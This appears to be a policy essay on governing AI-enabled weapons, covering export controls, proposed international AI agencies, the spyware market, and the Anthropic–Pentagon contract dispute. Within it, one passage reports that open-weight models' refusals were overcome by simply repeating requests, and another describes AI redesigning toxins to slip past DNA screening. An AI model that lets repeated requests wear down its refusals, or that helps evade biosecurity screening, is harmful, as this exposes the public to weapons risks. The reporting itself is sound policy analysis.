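The definition by purpose would work fairly well for AI. A law against developing or supplying an AI system for unlawful attacks would cover new models, whereas a list of forbidden models would soon be out of date. In the hypothetical case, the law would cover the person in State B who adapts the model to steer drones into people, but not the company in State A unless prosecutors could prove that the company intended such use. Chemical investigators can infer intent from quantity, because a farmer has no use for a tonne of nerve-agent precursor, but investigators could not infer intent this way from a downloaded model.

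Nuclear and chemical inspectors compare what entered a plant with what left it and what remains, so a theft can show up as a shortfall. Somebody who steals an AI model by copying it leaves the original in place, so the same accounting would show no shortfall.

The largest training runs, in which developers create a model by processing data, are easier to observe because they need tens of thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that can be detected from satellite images and electricity bills. The European Union's AI Act already requires something like a declaration, since developers must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training exceeds 10^25 calculations. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should periodically save snapshots of the model during training, which inspectors could later check against the developer's account of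 the run. This would help to confirm who is training the most powerful models and how, but not what customers later do with them. A small targeting model like the one in the invented case would need far too little computing power to be declared, so inspecting only the largest runs would repeat the weakness that Aum would have exploited.

A biological weapon designed with AI still has to be made, and someone who wants to build a virus from a digital sequence will usually order the DNA from a company. Many suppliers check orders against databases of dangerous organisms and verify the customer, but in most countries this screening is voluntary. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested it by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign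 known toxins so that screening software missed many of the new versions. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work, though the team did not make the toxins to test whether they worked.

Compulsory screening of DNA orders would be a good use of the disarmament model, because most weapon makers would have to pass through it, and it works whichever AI model produced the design. Small machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory will weaken it unless manufacturers build in the same checks. Drones are harder to screen because their motors and cameras are ordinary goods. The OPCW is nevertheless examining how armed groups might use drones to spread toxic chemicals, and whether existing law has gaps.

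### Chesterman's international AI agency

In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021) proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the nuclear bargain, countries without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them in return for help with energy and medicine, while the nuclear powers kept their advantage for the time being. Chesterman suggests a similar exchange between the leading AI states and the rest.

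The agency would uphold a few "red lines". States would ban autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and AI that nobody could control or contain. They would also prevent anyone from deploying a system that investigators could not trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer. A system might broadcast its identity, as an aircraft's transponder does, or carry a digital signature that nobody may remove. Chesterman rejects a universal register as unworkable because it might have to include almost every computer program. The agency would also share information about rogue systems and receive warnings of emergencies, much as states agreed to report nuclear accidents after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster.

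The emergency role is the easiest part to defend. The Hugging Face break-in showed that even a developer can be slow to recognise its own models' work. A duty to report such events to a common office would be a small burden and would not require anyone to agree on what counts as a weapon. Traceability would help with systems that companies run themselves, but less with downloaded models, because a person who can alter a model can probably remove its signature. Chesterman also concedes that identifying those behind rogue systems may be impossible.

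The bargain is the weakest part of the analogy. Nuclear help was valuable because few countries could provide it, but anyone can download capable AI models for free. The leading states would also be offering something that belongs largely to private companies. Chesterman wrote in 2021 that most states could not build AI weapons but that the gap would not last long, and Luis Wenus's people-chasing drone appeared in 2024.

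Even a successful AI agency would depend on governments to enforce its decisions. The IAEA has only about 2,500 staff and must turn to the Security Council when a country defies it. Chesterman acknowledges that the United States and China are especially wary of outside control. In 2024, a UN advisory body considered an AI agency but did not recommend creating one at that stage.

### A Security Council resolution on AI weapons

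The Security Council could instead adopt a version of Resolution 1540 for AI. It could oblige every state to make it a crime for private parties to build or supply autonomous weapons without authorisation, and to require developers to protect their most dangerous models from theft. The resolution would bind countries that would never sign a treaty and could take effect on the day of the vote.

Existing UN Security Council resolutions address part of this problem. Resolution 1540 covers unmanned systems only if they are specially designed to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which excludes a drone carrying ordinary explosives. Resolution 1373, adopted after the September 11 attacks, requires states to eliminate the supply of weapons to terrorists, and a 2017 resolution condemned the flow of drones and their components to Islamic State and al-Qaeda. None of these resolutions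 makes clear whether a downloadable targeting model is a weapon or a component.

The United States or Russia could veto a Security Council resolution on AI weapons, since both oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons. But Resolution 1540 left the permanent members' own arsenals alone, and they might accept an AI version that did the same, because they have as much reason as anyone to keep such weapons from armed groups. Other states would be right to call that one-sided. Drafting the resolution would be harder than in 2004, when the Council could build on treaties that already defined chemical and biological weapons. No treaty defines AI weapons. A broad definition could make ordinary robotics research a crime, and some governments would welcome an excuse to prosecute dissidents who write software.

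In the hypothetical case, a narrow resolution would require State B to outlaw adapting the model, and would give its police grounds to act if a parts supplier or an online contact reported the man. The company in State A could probably still publish the original model, unless the Council also told governments to require a license for releasing targeting software.

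## Export controls, downloadable models and the spyware market

Many governments already require a licence before listed goods, software or technical knowledge leave the country. These export controls put the duty to apply directly on the company, which can face prosecution if it does not. They work fairly well for shipments of chips but badly for software that anyone can download. Private firms have sold spyware under such licences for more than a decade, and determined sellers have stayed in business despite considerable pressure.

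### From control list to penalty

An American company that wants to sell servers full of advanced AI chips to a data centre in Malaysia first classifies them by finding the matching code on the US control list, which usually describes goods by technical performance. The code and the destination determine whether the company has to apply for a licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), servers of this kind have needed a licence for Malaysia since 19 November 2026, with an exception for buyers that have an American headquarters or parent.

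The company applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs these controls, and names the buyer, the final user and the purpose. Officials check the names against intelligence and the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods. They may also visit the site before or after the shipment. An exporter who wilfully breaks the rules risks up to twenty years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation.

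Many countries also have a "catch-all" rule for goods that are on no list. Under this rule, an exporter who knows that an ordinary camera will go into a prohibited weapon has to apply for a licence.

Officials have a lot of discretion over whom to blacklist. In November 2026 BIS put the Singapore company Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian firms on the Entity List, citing the risk that advanced chips would reach unauthorised customers. International Business Times' *US Blacklists Nvidia-Linked Firm Over China Chip Fears* (2026) reports that lawmakers asked why this had taken so long. Earlier that year a panel of US agencies had approved blacklisting the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

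### What the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Arms Trade Treaty cover

Governments coordinate their control lists so that a buyer refused in one country cannot just buy from another. The main forum is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 member states. It succeeded COCOM, a Cold War committee of 17 countries that kept sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, the founders also wanted to ease Russia's access to the world market in high technology, and Russia became a member. China and Israel are not members, although Israel follows the arrangement's lists.

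The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, is legally binding and has more than 110 parties, including China but not the United States or Russia. It requires each party to run an export control system for eight categories of conventional weapons, from battle tanks to small arms. A party may not authorise a transfer if it knows that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. It must also refuse an export when there is an overriding risk of serious violations of the law of war or human rights law.

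| Item | Wassenaar Arrangement | Arms Trade Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | Military drones, and civilian ones that can fly out of the operator's sight for at least an hour, or for half an hour if they can cope with strong gusts | Armed drones that fit a category such as combat aircraft or missiles |
| Chips | Some chips and powerful computers, but no agreed entry for the newest AI chips | Only as parts of a covered weapon, exported in a form that allows somebody to assemble it |
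| Software | Software specially designed for many listed items, and tools that create, control or deliver "intrusion software" | No category |
| Model weights (trained parameters) | No entry of their own, though weights designed for a listed weapon might count as its software | No category |

Both agreements apply to companies through national control lists. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025), for example, marks the entries that come from Wassenaar's lists of sensitive items. Wassenaar is not a treaty, and each member decides for itself which licences to grant.

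Wassenaar's members change the lists by consensus, which gives Russia a veto. They agreed on updates at their December 2025 meeting, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). But Russia had blocked several important additions, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that a growing number of states adopted them on their own. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) describes how the European Union added advanced computing circuits and quantum technology to its list in September 2025. Acting separately avoids the veto, but it leaves lists that differ from one country to another.

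### Published software

The largest gap for AI is an exemption for published material. Canada's list, according to Global Affairs Canada, exempts both technology that is "in the public domain" and basic scientific research. Wassenaar's dual-use list has a similar exemption for most software. The exemption is sensible, because without it a professor would need a licence to publish an article that foreigners might read. But it also means that releasing a controlled program to the whole world may be lawful even though emailing it to one foreign customer can be a crime.

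A January 2025 US regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, controlled exports of the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but excluded any model whose weights the developer had published. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that May that it would not enforce the regulation, and it removed the control on model weights in November 2026.

Governments can narrow the exemption. In 2013 the US State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take down its files for a 3D-printable pistol because posting them might amount to an unlicensed export. People had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times. After years of litigation, the Commerce Department adopted a rule in 2020 that requires a licence to post ready-to-print files for the frame or receiver of a firearm. A similar rule for targeting models would be possible, but American courts have treated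 computer code as a form of speech, and the rule would not remove copies already in circulation.

In the invented case, the company in State A would say that its model was public and needed no licence. State A might reply that the model was military software, and national law would determine whether the exemption for public software covers it. The person in State B is in a weaker position. If he sent the adapted model privately to the armed group, knowing what it was for, he probably exported a military item without a licence, though the police would have to discover the transfer before they could act.

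### Remote access, relocation and ordinary parts

A customer can use a chip remotely without importing it. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider shipped no goods, software or technology to the user. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could therefore rent them in a third country.

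The November 2026 rule is meant to stop this. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is equivalent to about 330 advanced Nvidia chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. BIS will presume the supplier knows of a violation if the data centre does not give enough information about its customers. A data centre that later changes customers may need a licence for chips it already has.

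WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS can impose every part of the rule without a law on remote access. BIS had asked Congress for one, and the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026, but it never took effect. The limit also doesn't cover anyone who rents only a few chips, which is enough to run many hacking tools or adapt a small targeting model. And a foreigner who uses an AI model on an American server receives only its answers, so the weights never leave the country.

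Companies can spread across borders too. The US Treasury described Intellexa, the consortium behind the Predator spyware, as "a complex international web of decentralized companies", according to Newsmax's *Trump Administration Removes Spyware-linked Execs From Sanctions List* (2025). In 2023 the Commerce Department blacklisted its firms in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia. A regulator in one of those countries could see only part of the business.

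Drones present a more basic problem because they can be built with ordinary commercial parts. When Ukrainian investigators took apart an Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone in 2022, they traced 40 of 52 components to American manufacturers, even though Iran had been under sanctions for decades. Most were chips of a kind used in household electronics. A control strict enough to keep such chips from Iran would have to cover a large share of the world's electronics trade.

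### How long a restriction on a closed model lasts

When a developer keeps a powerful model closed, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, this works like a private export control. The control lasts until somebody publishes a downloadable model with the same abilities. In October 2026, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that this takes six to seven months for hacking skills, using an index that Epoch AI compiles from cybersecurity tests.

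The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list GPT-5.4 (released in March, with a score of 157) and GPT-5.5 (released in April, with 162) as the closed models nearest to it. By then, the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests, so the estimate of six to seven months is approximate.

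The AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a slightly shorter delay in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was about four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and nearly seven months behind on the simulated attacks. AISI's internal tests for most of 2025 had shown a delay of six to ten months. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these results are a better measure of the gap between models than of the danger to a well-run company.

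Six months after Mythos Preview was announced, the best downloadable model still scored below its 165 on Epoch AI's index. Uren was therefore somewhat early in thinking, in June, that open-weight models had already made the debate over Mythos Preview moot. But six months is a short time for a government. The parties to the CCW gave themselves two years just to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons.

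Defenders can make good use of six months if they have access to the closed model. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces a summary of a new paper comparing 13 large American firms that received Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese technology firms that could not. The 13 disclosed about 120% more software flaws. The advantage fell to about 40% when they were compared with 26 large companies from outside China, which is probably the fairer test. Anthropic had also chosen the 13 itself, so some of the difference may not be due to the model.

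An open-weight model can still be dangerous if it scores lower than a restricted one. Mediafax also reports tests by the evaluation company Vals, in which a downloadable DeepSeek model achieved 73% of its objectives in simulated break-ins, against 81% for a restricted OpenAI model. Each attempt with DeepSeek cost two or three dollars. In another experiment, GLM-5.3 worked out how to attack six versions of the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. This cost about $1,000 per version, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. AISI found that the built-in refusals of the open-weight models it tested did little to hinder its tests. When DeepSeek's model declined a task, repeating the request a few times was enough to make it comply.

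### Computing power or capability

The United States has mostly used computing power to decide which AI is dangerous. Its chip restrictions of October 2022 set performance limits for hardware. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 calculations.

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that computing power is the wrong measure, because a small model built for one task can be a better weapon than a huge general one. Ukraine's army runs models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on small computers with roughly a fourteenth of the power of one advanced Nvidia chip. Someone in China has compiled a set of images, called Zhousidun, for training software to find the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. No limit on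 computing power would cover the Ukrainian models or the Chinese image set.

Their other complaint, a political one, is that officials never defined the "weaponisation" they wanted to prevent, so they had no fixed standard for judging a change in the rules. When the Trump administration allowed sales of powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in December 2025, in return for a share of the revenue, the argument was largely about trade and industrial advantage.

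Gupta and Reddie would instead ask what a system can do and how someone intends to use it. Under their definition, an AI system is weaponised if a person intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to gain an asymmetric advantage in a conflict, or to make either much easier. It is also weaponised if it has the "objective immediate capability" to do any of these things, whatever its developer intended. A crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets falls outside the definition.

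Under the proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US standards body, would run the tests on secure government computers. In a chemical test, a model would have to design a new poison and a route for making it, since a model that can only describe nerve agents is much less useful to an attacker. If the tests showed that a dangerous task needed only mid-range chips, the Commerce Department would have to change its thresholds.

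The definition would probably have covered the original targeting model in the invented case when it was released, because the man in State B needed only a modest adaptation to turn it into a weapon. But somebody would have had to submit the model for testing. A small company that plans to put a free model online, or a hobbyist working at home, has no reason to do so, and customs officers will not notice the upload. The definition also includes very broad terms, such as "psychological harm" and "asymmetric advantage", which could cover propaganda tools and military logistics software. Officials would have to decide which of thousands of such products to examine.

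The best argument for controlling computing power is that few companies can make the most advanced chips and officials can count them. The United States also starts from a strong position, since Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The general models with the strongest hacking skills came from companies with enormous amounts of computing power. An attacker also needs chips to run many copies of a model at once.

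Gupta and Reddie, however, point out that DeepSeek and the Chinese company Tencent trained leading models on chips that complied with the American rules. The lag of open-weight models does not prove that the rules work, because American companies might be ahead for other reasons, such as talent or money. Still, a limit that delays a rival's most powerful hacking models by some months is useful, although it does not protect against small drones.

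Gupta and Reddie do not claim that computing power is irrelevant. Officials can use a computing-power threshold to choose which of the largest models to test, then use the results to judge whether the threshold is in the right place. For small targeting models, catch-all rules and criminal law are more useful.

### NSO Group, from licence to blacklist

Commercial spyware is the closest working precedent for a privately developed digital weapon. It can break into a phone without any action by the owner, and governments have tried nearly every available kind of pressure on the firms that make it. Governments had advantages over these firms that they would lack against the publisher of an open-weight model, because a spyware firm has paying customers, needs outside suppliers and must keep finding new flaws as phone makers fix old ones.

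The best-known spyware maker is NSO Group, an Israeli company founded in 2010, whose Pegasus program can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. Israel's defence ministry must license each export, and NSO says it sells only to vetted governments to fight crime and terrorism. But investigators found that governments in Mexico and the Middle East had used Pegasus against journalists, dissidents and human rights workers, as Mint's *WhatsApp accuses Israeli spyware NSO Group's Pegasus of targeting users again* reports. The licences did not prevent this because the buyers were the governments Israel had approved. Export controls protect people abroad only if the licensing government cares how the customer will behave, and Israel had diplomatic reasons to approve the sales.

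In November 2021 the United States put NSO and a smaller Israeli rival, Candiru, on the Entity List. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) explains that this created a "presumption of denial", meaning that BIS would normally refuse any application to supply them. The listing cut NSO off from American technology and frightened its lenders and customers, though it did not forbid the company to sell Pegasus. Moody's warned that NSO might default on about $500 million of debt, and in 2022 the company dismissed around 100 employees and replaced its chief executive. Israel reportedly reduced the number of countries to which its firms could sell such tools from 102 to 37.

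### The WhatsApp lawsuit

WhatsApp and its owner Facebook, now called Meta, sued NSO in October 2019 for using WhatsApp's servers to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices. NSO argued that it was immune because it had acted as an agent of foreign governments. In 2021 an American appeals court rejected this argument in what one judge called an "easy case", according to Insurance Journal's *US Court Rejects Israeli Firm’s Immunity From Facebook Suit Over Malware* (2021). The decision matters for any private weapon maker with government customers because it denied NSO immunity even though NSO's customers would probably have been immune themselves.

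Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled in late 2024 that NSO was liable. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 for its losses and about $167 million in punitive damages. Hamilton then capped the punitive damages at nine times the losses, which reduced the total to the $4,447,190 recorded in Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025). An NSO witness had testified that a European government might pay $7 million to be able to spy on fifteen phones at a time, so one such contract could cover the judgment.

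Hamilton's October 2025 injunction barring NSO from targeting WhatsApp was a more serious threat. In a filing quoted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, NSO told the court that such an order could "force NSO out of business". NSO appealed, but Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal. In May 2026 a group of organisations filed Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in support of WhatsApp.

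Enforcing the injunction has been difficult. In June 2026 Meta asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, alleging that somebody had used NSO's technology to send malicious links to fewer than ten WhatsApp users, mostly in Jordan and Lebanon. Meta's investigator said he had found 23 new accounts with technical signs of NSO testing, but the company withheld details of how he had found them to avoid teaching spyware makers how to hide. Hamilton ruled in October that the evidence was not clear and convincing (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple had dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 because it feared exposing security information. AI companies that sue over the misuse of their models could also have to choose between proving their case and protecting their methods.

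### The Pall Mall Process and the size of the market

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to bring governments, companies and campaigners together on commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 more than twenty governments backed a code of practice, though Israel was not among its first supporters. Under the voluntary code, states should control exports, oversee their own use of such tools, avoid irresponsible vendors and help victims. The code also covers governments as customers, which export controls largely neglect. A state can hurt an abusive vendor by refusing to buy from it, which requires no court or inspector.

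It is hard to tell whether all this has made the market smaller, because buyers and sellers keep their contracts secret. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, counted 435 companies, investors and individuals involved in 42 countries in 2024, and 561 in 46 countries in 2025. Better research explains some of the increase, but the count gives no sign of a decline. It also showed that American investors had come to outnumber those from any other country.

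The United States has meanwhile eased some of its pressure. In August 2025 its immigration enforcement agency revived a $2 million contract with Paragon, another spyware firm founded in Israel. American investors bought control of NSO that autumn. In December the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa. An official told Reuters, in a story carried by Newsmax, that each had taken steps to separate from the consortium. MeriTalk's *Treasury Removes Sanctions on Spyware-Linked Executives* quotes a researcher at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates spyware, who asked when they had left and what they were doing now. Intellexa's founder stayed on the sanctions list, and NSO was still on the Entity List in June 2026.

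The pressure did hurt individual companies. NSO lost staff, money and eventually its independence, and it has failed to get off the blacklist. But customers could turn to other vendors, and demand is so high that shutting down one supplier mostly creates an opening for another. At least 74 governments bought spyware or similar tools from private firms between 2011 and 2023, according to the Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank.

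## When governments depend on the companies they regulate

Governments have tried to restrain the spyware trade while buying from it, and they face the same conflict with AI. A treaty can restrain a private developer only if some government is willing to enforce it. A government that needs the developer's product has reason not to, and may even want fewer limits than the developer does. In 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, punished Anthropic for refusing to drop two restrictions on its model Claude.

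### The regulator as customer

A penalty that stops a supplier from operating also takes its product away from the army that uses it, and replacing the product takes time. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the work was nearly complete. Meanwhile, American forces had used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report summarised in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

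Officials also depend on developers for knowledge. Anthropic briefed several agencies on Claude Mythos Preview before releasing it to outside companies through Project Glasswing. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports indicating that the National Security Agency and NASA then began using the model, within weeks of the Pentagon declaring Anthropic a danger to national security.

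Companies also depend on governments. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. A government can use that kind of pressure to make a company safer, for example by refusing to buy from careless developers, or to make it remove a safeguard. A foreign state that relies on Washington to restrain American developers has no say in which of these Washington chooses.

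### Limits on force in a contract

A procurement contract can contain rules on weapons that governments have failed to agree on in a treaty, because only the buyer and the seller have to consent. The terms for Pentagon users allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and take part in offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. The American military thus accepted a supplier's limit on autonomous weapons while American diplomats were resisting binding limits in Geneva.

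The limit applied only to Claude, so the Pentagon could use another company's model for the same purpose. A contract also gives no rights to the people a weapon might kill. Normally only the seller can complain of a breach, and the seller may never learn of one. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found that Anthropic's usage terms for the Pentagon were purely contractual. The company could not see how the military used Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

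Governments also write rules into contracts. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. No treaty prohibits autonomous weapons, and a 2023 Pentagon directive doesn't ban them either, though it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A supplier that accepts the clause therefore lets the Pentagon decide, subject to the law of war, whether to use the AI in fully autonomous weapons.

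The same method could serve the opposite purpose. In the invented case, if State A's army had been buying the drone-targeting model, the contract could have barred the company from publishing it. The person in State B could not then have downloaded it, and State A would have needed neither a treaty nor a new law. This works only for developers that want government business, and only if the officials who draft the contract think to cover resale and publication.

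### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn they discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

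Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake would be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, so requiring it to be lawful was too weak a limit.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is essential.

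Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, had written the memorandum calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, but on 4 March he emailed Amodei about the contract talks: "I think we are very close here."

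Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under one of the two laws to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended the measures before her but still allowed the Pentagon to change suppliers lawfully. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict.

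On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand and had gone beyond the law it relied on. The Pentagon had also changed its explanation, first warning that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, then citing only the risk that a future version might be "poisoned". Michael replied that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was right about the second designation, which Lin's case did not cover.

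The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The two outcomes are compatible because the laws differ.

| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Supply-chain security act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
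| Hostile motive | Required | Not required, according to the majority |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September |
| Effect | Permanent injunction against the designation and the wider bans | Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it |

The appeals judges did not dispute Anthropic's good intentions, but wrote that the test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the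 2018 act also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The courts disagreed about why the government acted. The appeals majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree to Contract Terms* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic had won military contracts despite arguing for limits on AI since its founding, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company rejected a contract term. Lin answered a similar argument by noting that the restrictions were two years old and that nobody in the government had called them a security risk until the dispute became public.

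The majority's chronology is good evidence that the refusal set off the exclusion, but it does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on unrelated civilian work. That ban went far beyond what the Pentagon needed to change suppliers and fits Lin's account better.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Three cases are a small sample, however, and unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can continue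 to exclude Claude.

Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He complained that its terms ruled out weapons development and software for managing battles, a much longer list of uses than the two described in the court record.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the action against Anthropic. OpenAI's contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems or for "high-stakes automated decisions", according to a July statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pentagon appears to have granted OpenAI the two limits it had refused Anthropic, and a third.

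The wording that OpenAI published in February suggests a narrower promise. It allowed all lawful purposes, but barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, this limit would relax too. Anthropic wanted a limit that would stay in place even if the policy changed. In a message to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract. OpenAI also kept its model on cloud servers, which gives it more opportunity to notice misuse than Anthropic had with models it handed over.

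### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX, unlike Anthropic, could interrupt a military operation. The company, which Elon Musk controls, began providing Ukraine with satellite internet through its Starlink network days after Russia's invasion in February 2022. Ukrainian troops soon relied on Starlink to communicate and fly drones.

In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk originally reported that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off Starlink coverage near the coast, cutting the drones' connection. Musk disputed this, and Isaacson corrected the account. Starlink had not been active around Crimea. The Ukrainians had thought it was, and urgently asked Musk to extend it there. He refused, saying that SpaceX would otherwise be complicit in a major act of war. He later added that American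 sanctions on Crimea barred him from activating the service without government approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from the president.

The correction matters for judging Musk, because declining to extend a service is easier to defend than cutting it off during an attack, but it matters less to the commander who lost the drones. In either version, the owner of a private company decided whether an attack in someone else's war could go ahead, and no treaty or court governed his decision.

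Reuters separately reported in July 2025, citing people familiar with the events, that Musk had ordered existing coverage shut off in parts of Ukraine, including areas around Kherson, during a counteroffensive in late September 2022. Troops reportedly lost contact and drones went dark. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but didn't specify the errors.

The Pentagon confirmed in June 2023 that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine, but withheld the terms. A contract can require a company to keep a service running in a defined area, which is safer for the customer than relying on the owner's goodwill, but the company keeps technical control. In February 2026 SpaceX worked with Ukraine to block unregistered terminals, many of which Russian troops had been using. Ukraine welcomed the block, although it depended on the same technical control that had thwarted the attack on Sevastopol.

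### Who should decide

Voters can remove a government that misuses force, but not the head of an AI company. Commanders also have to know that a weapon or planning tool will work when they need it. If every supplier wrote its own rules of war, an army might have to check a dozen policies before an operation, and any of them could change later. According to Michael's court declaration, Anthropic proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon phone the company for permission if it needed an exception to a restriction. No army could sensibly accept that in the middle of a battle. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

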